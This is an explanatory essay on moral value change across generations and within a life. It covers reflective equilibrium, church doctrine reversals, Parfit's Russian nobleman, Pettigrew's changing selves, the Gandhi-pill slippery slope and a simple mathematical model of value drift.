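# Can later generations reject what earlier ones would endorse? Value change, time-inconsistency and lasting moral agreement

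## The question and the terms it needs

Moral views change from one generation to the next, sometimes among people who have thought hard about them. Ethics is the study of which moral views are right, while metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, also has to account for the change. When one generation reaches a moral conclusion after reflection and a later generation rejects it after reflection, it is unclear which of them, if either, has authority over the other. It is also unclear whether careful thought could ever produce lasting agreement.

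The Lambeth Conference provides a small example. Leaders of the Anglican churches meet there about every ten years to discuss current questions and reach a consensus, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. In 1908 the bishops condemned contraception. Their Resolution 41 called on all Christians to shun "all artificial means of restriction" as demoralising to character and hostile to national welfare (Anglican Communion Office, *Resolutions Archive from 1908*, 2005). In 1930 their successors agreed, by 193 votes to 67, that couples could use methods other than abstinence if they felt a clear moral obligation to limit or avoid parenthood and had a morally sound reason not to abstain altogether (Resolution 15, Anglican Communion Office, *Resolutions Archive from 1930*, 2005). They still condemned contraception motivated by selfishness, luxury or mere convenience. But they thought modern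 life called for a fresh statement, partly because it had given new emphasis to the more equal partnership of men and women.

Both conferences met to deliberate, and both appealed to Christian principles. And the bishops of 1908 surely did not mean "wrong until 1930".

By a generation's conclusion, this report means the one that prevailed in it, since members of a generation can disagree. The 1908 conference split 87 to 84 over whether to bless the remarriage of someone who had divorced an adulterous spouse. In 1930 Furse, the bishop of St Albans, voted with the minority of 67. His *Marriage and Birth Control* (Furse, 1931) explains that he thought all contraceptives contrary to the law of God. He belonged to the later generation and presumably knew the majority's arguments.

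Value drift is change over time in what a person or population values, whether or not the change is an improvement. Reflection is deliberately revising one's values in light of facts, arguments and experience. People endorse a conclusion when they approve of it after reflecting, rather than merely holding it. A reversal occurs when a later self or generation, after reflecting, rejects a conclusion that the earlier one endorsed. If a population slowly forgets why it cared about something, that is value drift but not a reversal, because the change didn't come from reflection.

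The best-known account of reflecting well is the method of reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. A person starts from her considered judgments, which are the moral views she forms when she is well informed, is not scared or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. Suppose she accepts "never lie" and also judges that it is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. She has to revise one of them, and may revise either. In the wide version of the method, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant findings from psychology or economics. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political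 philosophy.

The method does not guarantee that everyone who follows it will reach the same conclusions. Rawls allowed that a person's conclusions may depend on the judgments she starts with or the course her reflection takes. This is called path dependence, and it includes dependence on the order in which considerations arise. David Copp objected that the method's standard of justification is unstable, since a person can change her mind even when no relevant fact has changed. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders reply that a thinker who learns of such effects can correct for them. Perhaps she can, though the 2015 result suggests that thinking harder is not enough. Either way, two generations can both follow the method in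 good faith and reach different conclusions.

### The puzzle

Let C be the conclusion in dispute. Four claims then look plausible:

1. Reflection gives a moral conclusion its authority. People should be guided by the conclusion because they endorse it after reflecting well.
2. The earlier generation reflected well and endorsed C.
3. The later generation reflected well and rejects C.
4. Neither generation can appeal to a standard outside reflection to show that it is right.

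Claims 1 and 2 imply that C has authority, while claims 1 and 3 imply that the rejection of C has authority. Claim 4 rules out any further authority that could decide between them. These conclusions become contradictory if we add the assumption that authority gained through good reflection holds for everyone who faces the same question. Without it, each conclusion might bind only the people who reached it. The earlier generation made this assumption when it expected any generation that reflected well to agree. It follows that the same people ought to accept C and ought to reject it.

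Coming later doesn't by itself make a generation's judgment better. Later generations have often learned more, but they can also forget things. Each is also earlier than the one that follows it, so if coming later were enough, no generation could rely on its own conclusions once the next had grown up.

Claim 4 is compatible with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or would think. If realism is true, there is a standard outside reflection, but people can consult it only by reflecting, so the two generations are no closer to settling their disagreement. Realism does change what their disagreement means, because if they contradict each other about one moral fact, one of them is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts and differ about what to put in their place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's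 *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes some who take moral convictions to be attitudes, such as desires, and others who take moral truth to vary with the group or the standards of the speaker. An anti-realist who wants to speak of error needs another account of it, and may turn to idealisation, which defines what people should value as what they would value under improved conditions such as full information.

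Realists often hope for convergence, the movement of different starting views towards the same conclusions under reflection. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on this hope, because religious influence had long constrained moral inquiry and secular moral reasoning was still young. Realists' opponents answer that some moral disagreements are radical, meaning that they would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. No one knows how many are radical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, philosophers have not settled which influences on a moral view, such as emotion, count as defects, and until they do, confident estimates look premature.

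There are three ways out of the puzzle.

One response is that one of the generations erred. This usually means denying claim 2 or claim 3, on the grounds that somebody reflected badly. A realist can also grant that both reflected well and hold that one still missed the truth, but then reflection is only evidence for a conclusion, and the realist must give up claim 1. It is hard to show who erred without assuming the point at issue. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2000) called the explanation of a change "vindicatory" if it makes sense of the old outlook, the new one and the passage between them in terms that give both sides reason to see an improvement. The natural sciences often manage this, since a later theory typically explains the observations that supported the earlier one. Williams doubted that the triumph of liberal ideas over the old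 hierarchical order passes the test. The liberals did not necessarily win by argument, because the defenders of the old order did not share the aims that liberal ideas were supposed to serve better. Calling the old order wrong then means little more than that it fails by arguments whose purpose is to make such outlooks fail.

Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, develops the idea by separating histories of discovery, of progress and of change. A reversal can then count as progress even among people who doubt that there was a truth to discover. Lambeth's reversal on contraception seems to fall somewhere between these categories. A bishop of 1908 would have recognised the appeal to Christian principles and welcomed the condemnation of selfish motives, but he might well have balked at the equal partnership.

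Or one can say that authority is relative to a time, so C was right for the earlier generation and is wrong for the later one. This drops the assumption that authority carries over from one generation to another. It may also remove the disagreement. If "contraception is wrong" meant only "wrong by our standards", the bishops of 1908 and 1930 could both have spoken truly without contradicting each other. Some relativists avoid this by holding that everyone is talking about the same claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. At most one generation is then right from any given standpoint, but no standpoint is neutral.

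The view is harder to defend in a case like slavery. *Development in Moral Doctrine* (Noonan, 1993) recounts that the Catholic Church taught as late as 1860 that owning another human being was no sin. Few people now want to say that this was right for 1860. They may prefer a weaker claim, which Noonan also makes, that people should be judged by the moral demands of their own day. That claim is about blame. A slaveholder might be less to blame for a mistake that everyone around him shared, but it would still be a mistake.

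The remaining response is that authority belongs to the continuing process of reflection rather than to any single verdict. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", and T. M. Scanlon denied that a conscientious search for equilibrium by itself shows that the resulting principles are justified. On this view, the resolutions of 1908 and 1930 are two stages of one inquiry. But people can only act on somebody's verdict, and Anglican couples needed one in their own lifetimes. Censorship or laziness can also corrupt the process, so someone has to judge whether it is still working properly, and generations may disagree about that too.

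### Five causes of a reversal

Which response fits depends a good deal on why the reversal happened. Scanlon advises two people whose reflective equilibria differ to retrace their steps and see whether they started from different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. Wherever they diverged, they can ask who chose better. Comparing generations in the same way, we find five kinds of cause for a reversal.

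New facts are the easiest to deal with. Someone who supports the death penalty because he thinks it deters murder may change his verdict on learning that it does not, and he can do so without changing his moral outlook. Ignorance of such facts is a popular explanation of moral disagreement, perhaps too popular. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the idea that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts. The explanation therefore needs to be established in each case rather than assumed.

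Reasoning can improve without new information. For example, a later generation may notice that two inherited rules conflict, or draw a distinction that earlier generations missed.

People with different starting values can reach different conclusions even if they reason flawlessly from their considered judgments. The new weight given to equality between husband and wife in 1930 looks like a change in starting values, though a bishop in the majority might have said that he was only working out what his church had always taught about marriage.

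Generations can also hold different standards of good reflection. The first and main ground Furse gave for thinking contraception wrong was a "strong instinctive feeling" of repugnance. Peter Singer would give such feelings little consideration. He has argued that some emotional reactions to moral cases evolved in response to circumstances that no longer exist, and that they deserve no special weight in moral theory. People who disagree about this will sort the same evidence differently, and each side will think the other has reflected badly. In that case, the two generations cannot even agree that claims 2 and 3 are both true.

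Finally, some causes explain why people hold a view but are not reasons to hold it. Self-interest makes people resist a principle that condemns what they want to do. Fashion also changes opinion, and so does selection, when the holders of one view come to outnumber the rest. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett argued that the American South's tolerance for answering insults with violence began with settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation deterred cattle thieves. This may explain the code of honour well, but it gives someone without cattle no reason to adopt the code. Cohort replacement, the change in a population's average views as older people die and younger ones take their place, can reverse the majority view without anyone changing their mind. Such a reversal does not show whether the young had good reasons for their view.

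Real cases mix these causes. According to Noonan, popes, councils and theologians taught from at least 1150 to 1550 that seeking any profit on a loan was the mortal sin of usury. The teaching changed in substance during the sixteenth century, though the Church formally acknowledged the change only in the nineteenth. Europe had moved from an agricultural to a commercial economy, and theologians had begun to listen to otherwise decent Christians who were bankers. They also re-examined certain contracts in light of others they already accepted, and shifted their attention from the loan to the lender and the investment he gave up by lending. The comparison of contracts looks like better reasoning. The commercial economy was a new fact, because lenders now had more profitable uses for their money, but it also gave many people an interest in ending the ban. That interest doesn't invalidate the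 reasons for the change, but we can seldom tell from history whether such reasons would have been enough without it.

It is even debatable whether this was a reversal. Noonan grants that the old rule, read narrowly as a ban on profit without a just title to it, may still stand. *Usury and Interest*, an article on the later followers of Thomas Aquinas, goes further. It rejects the impression that they forgot his view of usury as a sin, and describes debates about how his teaching applied in different circumstances. To the extent that this is right, the same rule was being applied to changed circumstances.

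The distinction matters beyond usury. A generation's values can be treated as a rule V that leads from its beliefs B about the world to moral conclusions. The earlier generation reasoned from V₁ and B₁ to C, and the later one reasons from V₂ and B₂ to the rejection of C. The test is what the earlier generation would have concluded from its own values and the later beliefs, V₁ and B₂. If it too would have rejected C, the change in beliefs is enough to explain the reversal. The later generation has then done what the earlier one would have wanted, and there is no dispute over whose judgment should prevail. If the earlier generation would still have accepted C, its values differ from those of its successors, and more information would not have changed its mind.

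The test is harder to apply in practice than in theory, because experience can change beliefs and values together. Noonan credits Europe's turn to religious liberty largely to its long and bloody experience of persecution, but he adds that experience alone contains no evaluation, so people had to judge it in the light of something else. Those who lived through persecution learned what it does, and they may also have come to mind it more. We therefore cannot simply imagine an earlier generation with their beliefs and see what it would conclude.

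### The dilemma of preservation

A generation may want to protect its conclusions if it expects later generations to reverse them. It may foresee that its plans are time-inconsistent, meaning that its successors will no longer think them best when the time comes to carry them out. It can then try precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices because one expects to choose differently. It can also use entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. The most extreme case is lock-in, a state in which changing the values or institutions is impossible or very difficult.

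A generation that locks in its values also locks in its mistakes, but if it leaves its values open to change, it may lose what it rightly cares about. It cannot lock in only the correct values, because its mistaken ones seem just as right to it. If it had recognised them as mistakes, it would already have dropped them.

Noonan's history has examples both for and against letting later generations overturn earlier views. In 1841 the American bishop Francis Kenrick, a learned man, wrote in a treatise on moral theology that owning slaves was no sin against nature if one treated them humanely. If the church had been able to lock in its considered views that year, it would have locked in this one. Pope Leo XIII attacked the institution itself in 1890. In the 1960s the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right, against more than twelve centuries of contrary teaching. Anyone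 who thinks the council was right will be reluctant to leave the next council free to bring back the persecution of heretics.

An obvious compromise is to fix a few very general principles and leave the rest open. Noonan holds that love of God and neighbour, justice and charity never alter, and that everything else may develop. But "love your neighbour" was in force the whole time the Church accepted slavery. Such a general principle rules out very little by itself, and a more specific one brings back the risk of fixing an error in place. Noonan also defends a presumption in favour of present rules, because he guesses that most proposed changes would do harm. How firmly those rules are preserved then depends on how much a reformer has to prove. This leaves open how strong the presumption should be, and a strong enough one would have kept the ban on usury.

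A durable consensus would escape the dilemma. This is an agreement that later generations would keep after reflecting for themselves, without anyone forcing or manipulating them, so nobody would need to fix it in place. But a generation cannot be sure it has one, and neither unanimity nor longevity is much evidence that it does. The doctrine that rulers should suppress heresy had both for over 1,200 years, and for much of that time a Christian who rejected orthodoxy after reflection risked being burned at the stake.

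## Parfit's Russian nobleman: a young man binds his older self

A person can face the dilemma of preservation within his own life when he expects to lose his convictions. Parfit invented the best-known case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and retold it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. She should regard the man who asks for her consent as only a later self, or, in the 1984 version, "his corrupted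 later self". She promises. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and declares that he releases her from her promise.

The document and the promise are both forms of precommitment. The document gives the wife a veto, and the promise commits her to using it.

Can the older nobleman release his wife from her promise? Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit thinks most of us believe this whatever the promise was about, provided the recipient is of sound mind. Suppose you promise a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. His begging does not release you, but that is because addiction clouds his judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Odysseus's. The wording of a commitment cannot make it impossible to cancel. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then orders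 them to retreat, they should retreat.

The wife may think that her husband's judgement has gone, in which case he is like the smoker. But suppose she thinks he is lucid and accepts the ordinary rule about release. Then she can believe she is still bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. She would be like someone who promised a dying man to help his children, in that nobody alive could release her.

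This argument rests on a premise about what makes someone the same person over time. On what Parfit called the Simple View, identity is a deep further fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which he defended, identity consists in bodily and psychological continuity. Psychological continuity is made up of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. A person can have many or few of these connections to his past, so what matters in identity comes in degrees. Parfit compared people to nations. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted the people and political system of England, there is no further question whether a nation ceased to exist. We can divide England's history into successive nations where this helps, and a life into successive selves.

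Parfit wrote that the wife might plausibly regard herself as not released, and that this is partly a truth about her emotions, since she loves the young man she married. The Complex View makes her belief more plausible but does not entail it. Critics sometimes read him as claiming more. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, takes him to commend her refusal.

### Testing the premise

If the Simple View is true, the older man is the person the wife made her promise to, and by the ordinary rule he can release her from it. Parfit's argument then fails, though the young man's plan might still succeed, because being released from a promise to refuse doesn't oblige her to consent. She no longer has to refuse to avoid betraying somebody, but she still has her veto and may use it because she shares the socialist ideals or because the peasants are counting on the land.

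A defender of the promise could also object that if the ordinary rule has no exceptions, nobody can promise the young man the protection he wanted against a sober change of mind. This is a real drawback, though the example of the general suggests that most of us already accept something like it.

Oddly, the plan is harder to defend if the Complex View is true. Parfit thinks it plausible that a promise can bind only a person's present self, just as it cannot bind other people. Beck points out that the young man's scheme seems to break this rule. If the older man is a different self, the young man is giving away someone else's inheritance.

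Parfit could answer that the promise binds the wife and not the older man, and that the land changes hands by a legal deed, much as a will can pass over people who hoped to inherit. That seems right about promising, but it doesn't answer the worry. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Parfit argues that we ought to stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. The more the two men are like different people, the less standing the older one has to release the wife, but also the less right the young one has to give away what the older one would have owned. Perhaps justice to the peasants is reason enough to impose the loss, but then the case rests on justice and would be just as strong if the two men were one person.

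Beck also objects that some twenty years have passed for the wife too, so her connections to the woman who made the promise have weakened, and by Parfit's reasoning so has her obligation. The husband has lost his ideals but presumably kept many of his memories, projects and traits. She made her promise to her husband, "not only to the socialist aspect of him", so he keeps some of his power to release her. Beck thinks no one can say whether his partial power cancels her partial obligation. And if the change in him really is like a death, Beck adds, she is now his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent.

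### Corrupted or persuaded

The word "corrupted", which Parfit added in 1984, matters more than it may seem to. The argument from identity does not depend on it, because the connections between a man's earlier and later selves weaken when his character changes, for better or worse.

Parfit's own example of the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis, which he uses to illustrate a great break within a life, shows this. Imagine that the young Francis had foreseen his conversion with horror and had made a friend promise never to let him give away his property. The saint differs from that youth as much as the landowner differs from the socialist. So if the landowner cannot release his wife from her promise, the saint cannot release his friend. Yet few readers would want the friend to keep the promise. We could say that the friend is still bound but that better reasons outweigh the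 obligation. To know how much weight either promise has, we would then first need to know which changes are improvements, and the theory of identity cannot settle that.

How the nobleman lost his ideals therefore matters. He might have learned that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders. If the young socialist had known this, he would have wanted a different plan, so his wife would serve his values by revoking the document. Or years of argument might have convinced him that the peasants have no special claim to the land, which would be a reversal. Or he might have grown used to comfort. In the original story his ideals "fade", which sounds more like the last of these, though self-interest and argument may be as hard to separate here as they were in the case of usury. The older man may also regard his socialism as a corruption that he picked up from friends at university.

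Parfit distinguishes between kinds of desire in a way that helps clarify what a person owes to attitudes he no longer has. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I still feel like swimming then, and if I don't, I lose nothing by not swimming. Other desires have no such condition. After talking to a stranger on a train about her ambitions, I may strongly want her to succeed, even if she does so after I have forgotten her and stopped caring, as I know I soon will.

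An unconditional desire can disappear without any change of judgement. From the age of 7 until he was 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He stopped wanting it without coming to think that poetry mattered less. He found it hard to believe that, years later, his old desire gave him a reason to try to write poems. But if a past desire rested on a value judgement that the person now rejects, Parfit thinks it plausible that the person can ignore the desire, unless the change of mind was a corruption.

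The nobleman's wish to give away the land is unconditional, since the document is meant to ensure that the wish is fulfilled even after he stops wanting it. So the older man cannot dismiss the wish just because he no longer has it. But the wish rested on a judgement about justice. If, on reflection, he now rejects that judgement, the strength of the old wish gives him no reason to act on it. If he still thinks the young man was right and merely cares less, he has the same reason to give up the land as before, though he also has a motive to forget that reason.

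### Whose values should govern the choice

The young man's problem looks different, because he has to deal with attitudes he will hold in the future. Parfit quotes a passage from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that describes a similar problem. Someone now values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He might give these future values no weight because he is convinced they are worthless. Or he might treat both sets of values as preferences under a higher principle, "Live in the life-style of your choice", and make sure he can still become respectable later.

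Parfit argues that the second response is wrong when the person believes that values can be better or worse justified. That response would require a young radical not to sign petitions that might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, and to give ideals he finds contemptible as much weight as those he believes in. Parfit concludes that when choices rest on values, people should give priority to the values they hold at the time of choosing.

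If the nobleman thought that the particular views he will hold at fifty were better justified than his present ones, he would in effect have changed his mind already. This weakens the argument that he should defer to his later self because he expects to grow wiser. Parfit takes more seriously the charge that it is arrogant to assume that one is more likely to be right now than at some other time. But if this is a reason to give equal weight to one's later values, it is as good a reason to give equal weight to the values of every other person who seems as likely to be right. Parfit admits that he feels drawn to both sides.

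The claim that only present attitudes count is less plausible when ideals are not involved. Someone who will be hungry tonight has a reason to go shopping this afternoon, even if she isn't hungry then. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that the reasons we will have later sometimes carry authority now, and sees this as a challenge for anyone who derives reasons from desires. But hunger is not a rival ideal, and the nobleman can provide for his needs in old age without supporting the political views he will hold then.

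Parfit's answer has the awkward result that the young Russian is rational to sign the document and his older self is rational to ask his wife to revoke it. Neither self has authority over the other, and the outcome depends on the wife, who has to act on her own values.

#### Weighing the selves together

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018; published as a book in 2019), Pettigrew looks for a less one-sided approach. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, each with its own values. The chooser scores an option by taking a weighted average of the values that these selves would place on the life it leads to.

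One of his examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, which matters to her at present. But research suggests that police training shifts recruits' values to fit the job. Suppose her past and present selves put the police career at 2, and that her future self, if she joined, would put it at 18. All her selves put the conservation career at 6. If the future self gets weight w, and the other two share the rest, then

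police career = 2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w
conservation career = 6

so she should join the police only if w is greater than 1/4.

With equal weights for the three selves, w is 1/3 and she joins. Pettigrew thinks equal weights cannot be right in general, because they make it too attractive to adapt one's values to one's circumstances. Suppose a woman values life in her oppressive society at 2, and could campaign for reforms that would give her a society she values at 3. If she could instead teach herself to approve of the oppression, so that her future self valued the unreformed society at 6, the average would be (2 + 2 + 6)/3, or about 3.3. Since this is more than 3, equal weights imply that she ought to teach herself to approve. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and proposes giving a self less weight the further its relevant values are from those of the present self.

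Pettigrew applies this to a modern nobleman called Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando knows that in retirement he will want the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself. But should Fernando still do so if he will want the money very badly when he retires?

Made-up numbers for the Russian case illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at v. If the older man's weight is w and the young man's is 1 − w, giving the land away scores 10(1 − w) and keeping it scores vw. If v is 10, the plan goes ahead as long as w is below 1/2. If v is 40, w has to be below 1/5. With a fixed weight, a greedy enough older man could defeat the plan. Pettigrew replies that a greedier self is also a more distant one, so its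 weight drops as its demands rise, and the two effects balance. But they balance only if the weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to v, and the idea that distant selves count for less does not guarantee this.

The weights also depend on who is choosing. At fifty, the nobleman gives more weight to his current values than to the young socialist's, and may well reach the opposite answer. Pettigrew accepts that changing weights can make a person's plans time-inconsistent, and that others can exploit this by leading her through a series of choices that each look best at the time but leave her with less than she could have had for certain. He denies that this makes her irrational. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew's short restatement of his view, compares the present self to someone who holds power for a while and then steps down. He suggests that we owe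 some weight to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from, but admits that such duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". They would not help the young socialist much, since he is giving up land he does not yet have, and the older man makes most of the sacrifice.

Other philosophers doubt that we know enough to do these sums. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that before some experiences, such as becoming a parent, people cannot know how they will value the life that follows. Pettigrew answered that they can treat this as one more uncertainty and assign probabilities to it. Paul replied that people who settle such a choice by statistics about others are not choosing authentically, and Sarah Moss has objected that the statistics do not give them the knowledge they need to act on. In Pettigrew's retelling, the nobleman relies on evidence of this kind, having seen too many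 young socialists turn bourgeois. That may justify a precaution, but it is a weak basis for deciding how much the older man's wishes should count.

#### Being glad afterwards

People often let their future attitudes decide what they do now, reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this works. It seems fine for deciding to finish a paper rather than go to the cinema. But a fourteen-year-old girl wondering whether to conceive a child can correctly predict that if she does, she will love the child and be glad that it exists, and it hardly follows that she should conceive now.

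Harman thinks it is entirely reasonable for a mother to prefer a world with her child in it, even if she grants that her life would have gone better had she waited. So the mistake lies not in the girl's later attitude but in a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs at every time aim at the truth, but preferences have no such common aim. Which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom one loves, and the girl does not yet love the child.

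Pettigrew goes further and thinks the reasoning is always defective, because it compares the wrong things. Suppose a restaurant has two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Only the second menu will leave you glad you got that dessert rather than the other, but the first is plainly the better one to order.

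Suppose the older nobleman has raised his children on the estate and loves the place. His wish to keep it may be quite reasonable and still give the young man no reason to keep it for him. Moral conclusions are harder to set aside. If there are moral facts, a judgement about what the peasants are owed aims at the truth, as other beliefs do, and the young man cannot dismiss a later verdict that he expects to reach on better evidence. Harman's objection is therefore much stronger against attachments than against a considered change of mind.

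### From selves to generations

Parfit compared successive selves with successive generations, but he reasoned from generations to selves. Most of us, he wrote, think that our children are not bound by our commitments, and someone who accepts the Complex View may come to think the same about his later selves. The nobleman's case therefore gives little support to a generation that wants to bind its successors, because the separation that caused trouble for the young man's plan is complete between generations.

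Some of the case does carry over. A generation that entrenches a rule has to rely on someone like the wife, perhaps a court, to hold out against later requests, but over the decades new people with their own values will fill the court. The generation also has to ask whether its successors will have been corrupted or persuaded, and its confidence is no better a guide than the young man's. Harman's point also applies, since people whose grandparents met as refugees may be glad of the events that produced their families, but this does nothing to justify the war. And if we owe something to past selves for their sacrifices, we may owe something to earlier generations for theirs, though gratitude is only a reason to listen to them, not a duty to obey.

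The differences mostly count against the earlier generation. Its successors are other people, so when it gives something away on their behalf, it cannot claim to bear the loss itself, whereas the nobleman gives up an estate he would have enjoyed. The successors also made no promise and asked for none. Odysseus, whom defenders of constitutional precommitment like to cite, ordered his men to tie him to the mast, so he was binding himself and not other people.

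The successors also never held the earlier ideals, so if someone asks them why they gave those ideals up, they can reply that the question has nothing to do with them. The husband can't say this when his wife reminds him of what he used to believe and asks what changed, though he may have a good answer. Every generation tries to some extent to bring up the next in its ideals. But if it does so by hiding the objections, its successors will hold the ideals without having endorsed them, and may drop them when they meet the first good argument against them.

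## The Gandhi pill: small approved changes that add up to a rejected one

The Russian nobleman feared one large change he could see coming. People can also end up with values they would once have hated by agreeing to a long series of small changes. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) uses a story about Gandhi to show how.

Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he knows people would die and doesn't want that. Then someone offers him the same sum to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance still wouldn't kill anyone, and Gandhi could save lives by giving the money to charity. So he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

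Suppose Gandhi decides before he starts that five pills would be all right, because at 95% he can still be sure of living by his pacifist ideals. After taking them, he cares a little less about pacifism than he did when he made the plan, and 90% doesn't look like a disaster to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points less reluctant to murder than himself, the Gandhi at 95% will go down to 90%, the one at 90% will go down to 85%, and so on. After a hundred pills, he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

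Each pill makes Gandhi slightly more dangerous and changes the standard he will use to judge the next one. If he had kept his original standard, he would have stopped at 95%. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work like this when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests that the Catholic Church may fear something similar when it defends a traditional practice, since people who give up one practice may lose some of the respect for tradition that protects the others.

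### The fence

Gandhi could refuse even the first pill, but then he would turn down a nearly free million dollars. Alexander instead proposes a fence, a limit that Gandhi picks in advance and makes into a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. He could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his own oath, he could give a friend his most treasured possessions and ask the friend to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. This is a precommitment, and the friend's role is much the same as that of the nobleman's wife.

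An arbitrary limit can help because it changes what the chooser compares. Alexander describes playing a computer game when he wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seems harmless, and at 12:10 so does another ten. But if midnight is the only limit he is likely to respect, his choice is between stopping now and playing all night, and the thought of playing all night scares him into turning off the computer.

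In theory, foresight alone could stop Gandhi. Suppose each Gandhi works out where his successors will stop, and refuses the next pill if that is more than five points below him. A Gandhi at 5% will go to zero, which is within his tolerance. A Gandhi at 6% refuses, because one more pill leads to zero, six points down. A Gandhi at 12% refuses because one more pill leads to 6%. The stopping places are the multiples of six, so the original Gandhi can safely take four pills and stop at 96%. But this works only if every Gandhi knows exactly where the slope ends and how tolerant all the others will be. Real people know neither, so a simple line is more useful to them.

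The Gandhi at 95% would also want a fence, but he would put it at 90%. Someone therefore has to hold him to a fence that he no longer thinks is in the right place. A fence can also protect bad values as well as good ones. If a murderer took pills that each made him 1% more peaceful, he could use a fence to make sure he stayed a murderer.

A first step does not always lead to a slide. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years with little objection. He presumes that tradition protects such exceptions to free speech, making them new fences.

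### Why approval does not carry along a chain

The story illustrates a general result. Let each person's values be a position v on a scale, and say that A approves of B if the difference between them is no more than some tolerance t:

|v(A) − v(B)| ≤ t

Suppose three generations hold values at 0, 2 and 4 on a scale, and each approves of values within 3 units of its own. The founders approve of their children, and the children approve of the grandchildren, but the founders do not approve of the grandchildren, who are 4 units away. Unlike "taller than", "close enough to" is not a transitive relation, so it does not always carry along a chain.

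Each generation judges a change against its own current values, so a series of approved changes can end in values the first generation would reject. This wouldn't happen if every generation applied the same fixed standard, such as "at least 95% of the original Gandhi's reluctance". Careful reflection at every step doesn't solve the problem, and proposals for idealisation that rely on a series of small approved steps face it too.

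If every generation tolerates the same amount of difference, the founders and the last generation disapprove of each other equally, because the distance between their values is the same in both directions. The chain explains how values can reverse without any generation breaking sharply with its parents, but not whether the founders or the last generation are right.

### A model of drift and pull

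Suppose each generation's values lie one unit from its parents' on a single line, and every generation tolerates a difference of up to three units.

If all the moves go in the same direction, generation n is n units from the founders, who would approve of the third generation and reject the fourth.

If each generation is equally likely to move either way, many of the moves cancel out. A population at distance D ends up at D + 1 or D − 1, and the average of the two squares is D² + 1. The average squared distance therefore grows by one with every generation. After n generations it is n, and the typical distance is its square root:

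typical distance = √n

This reaches three after nine generations, though some histories will stray further and others less far. About 18% of histories would be outside the founders' tolerance after nine generations, and about 76% after a hundred.

Now add a pull. The founders start at some common point, and each later generation moves 10% of the way back to that point before taking its own random step. If S is the average squared distance, the next generation's value is 0.81S + 1. This settles where

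S = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3, so typical distance ≈ 2.3

The founders would still approve of most of their descendants, however many generations passed, but at any given time there would be roughly a one in five chance that values had drifted by more than three units.

This comforting result depends on where the founders begin. Their descendants gather around the common point, so if the founders start more than about 1.9 units from it, the typical distance between founders and remote descendants will exceed three units. The pull must also be strong enough to counter the drift. With a 10% pull against steady drift in one direction, the fourth generation is still out of range, at about 3.4 units, and later generations approach a distance of ten. Keeping them within three units would take a pull of at least a third.

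A moral realist may hope that moral truth exerts such a pull in real life. If careful thought tends to expose moral mistakes, generations that stray from the truth will tend to return to it. But if the founders were far from the truth, their descendants would correctly settle on values the founders disapprove of.

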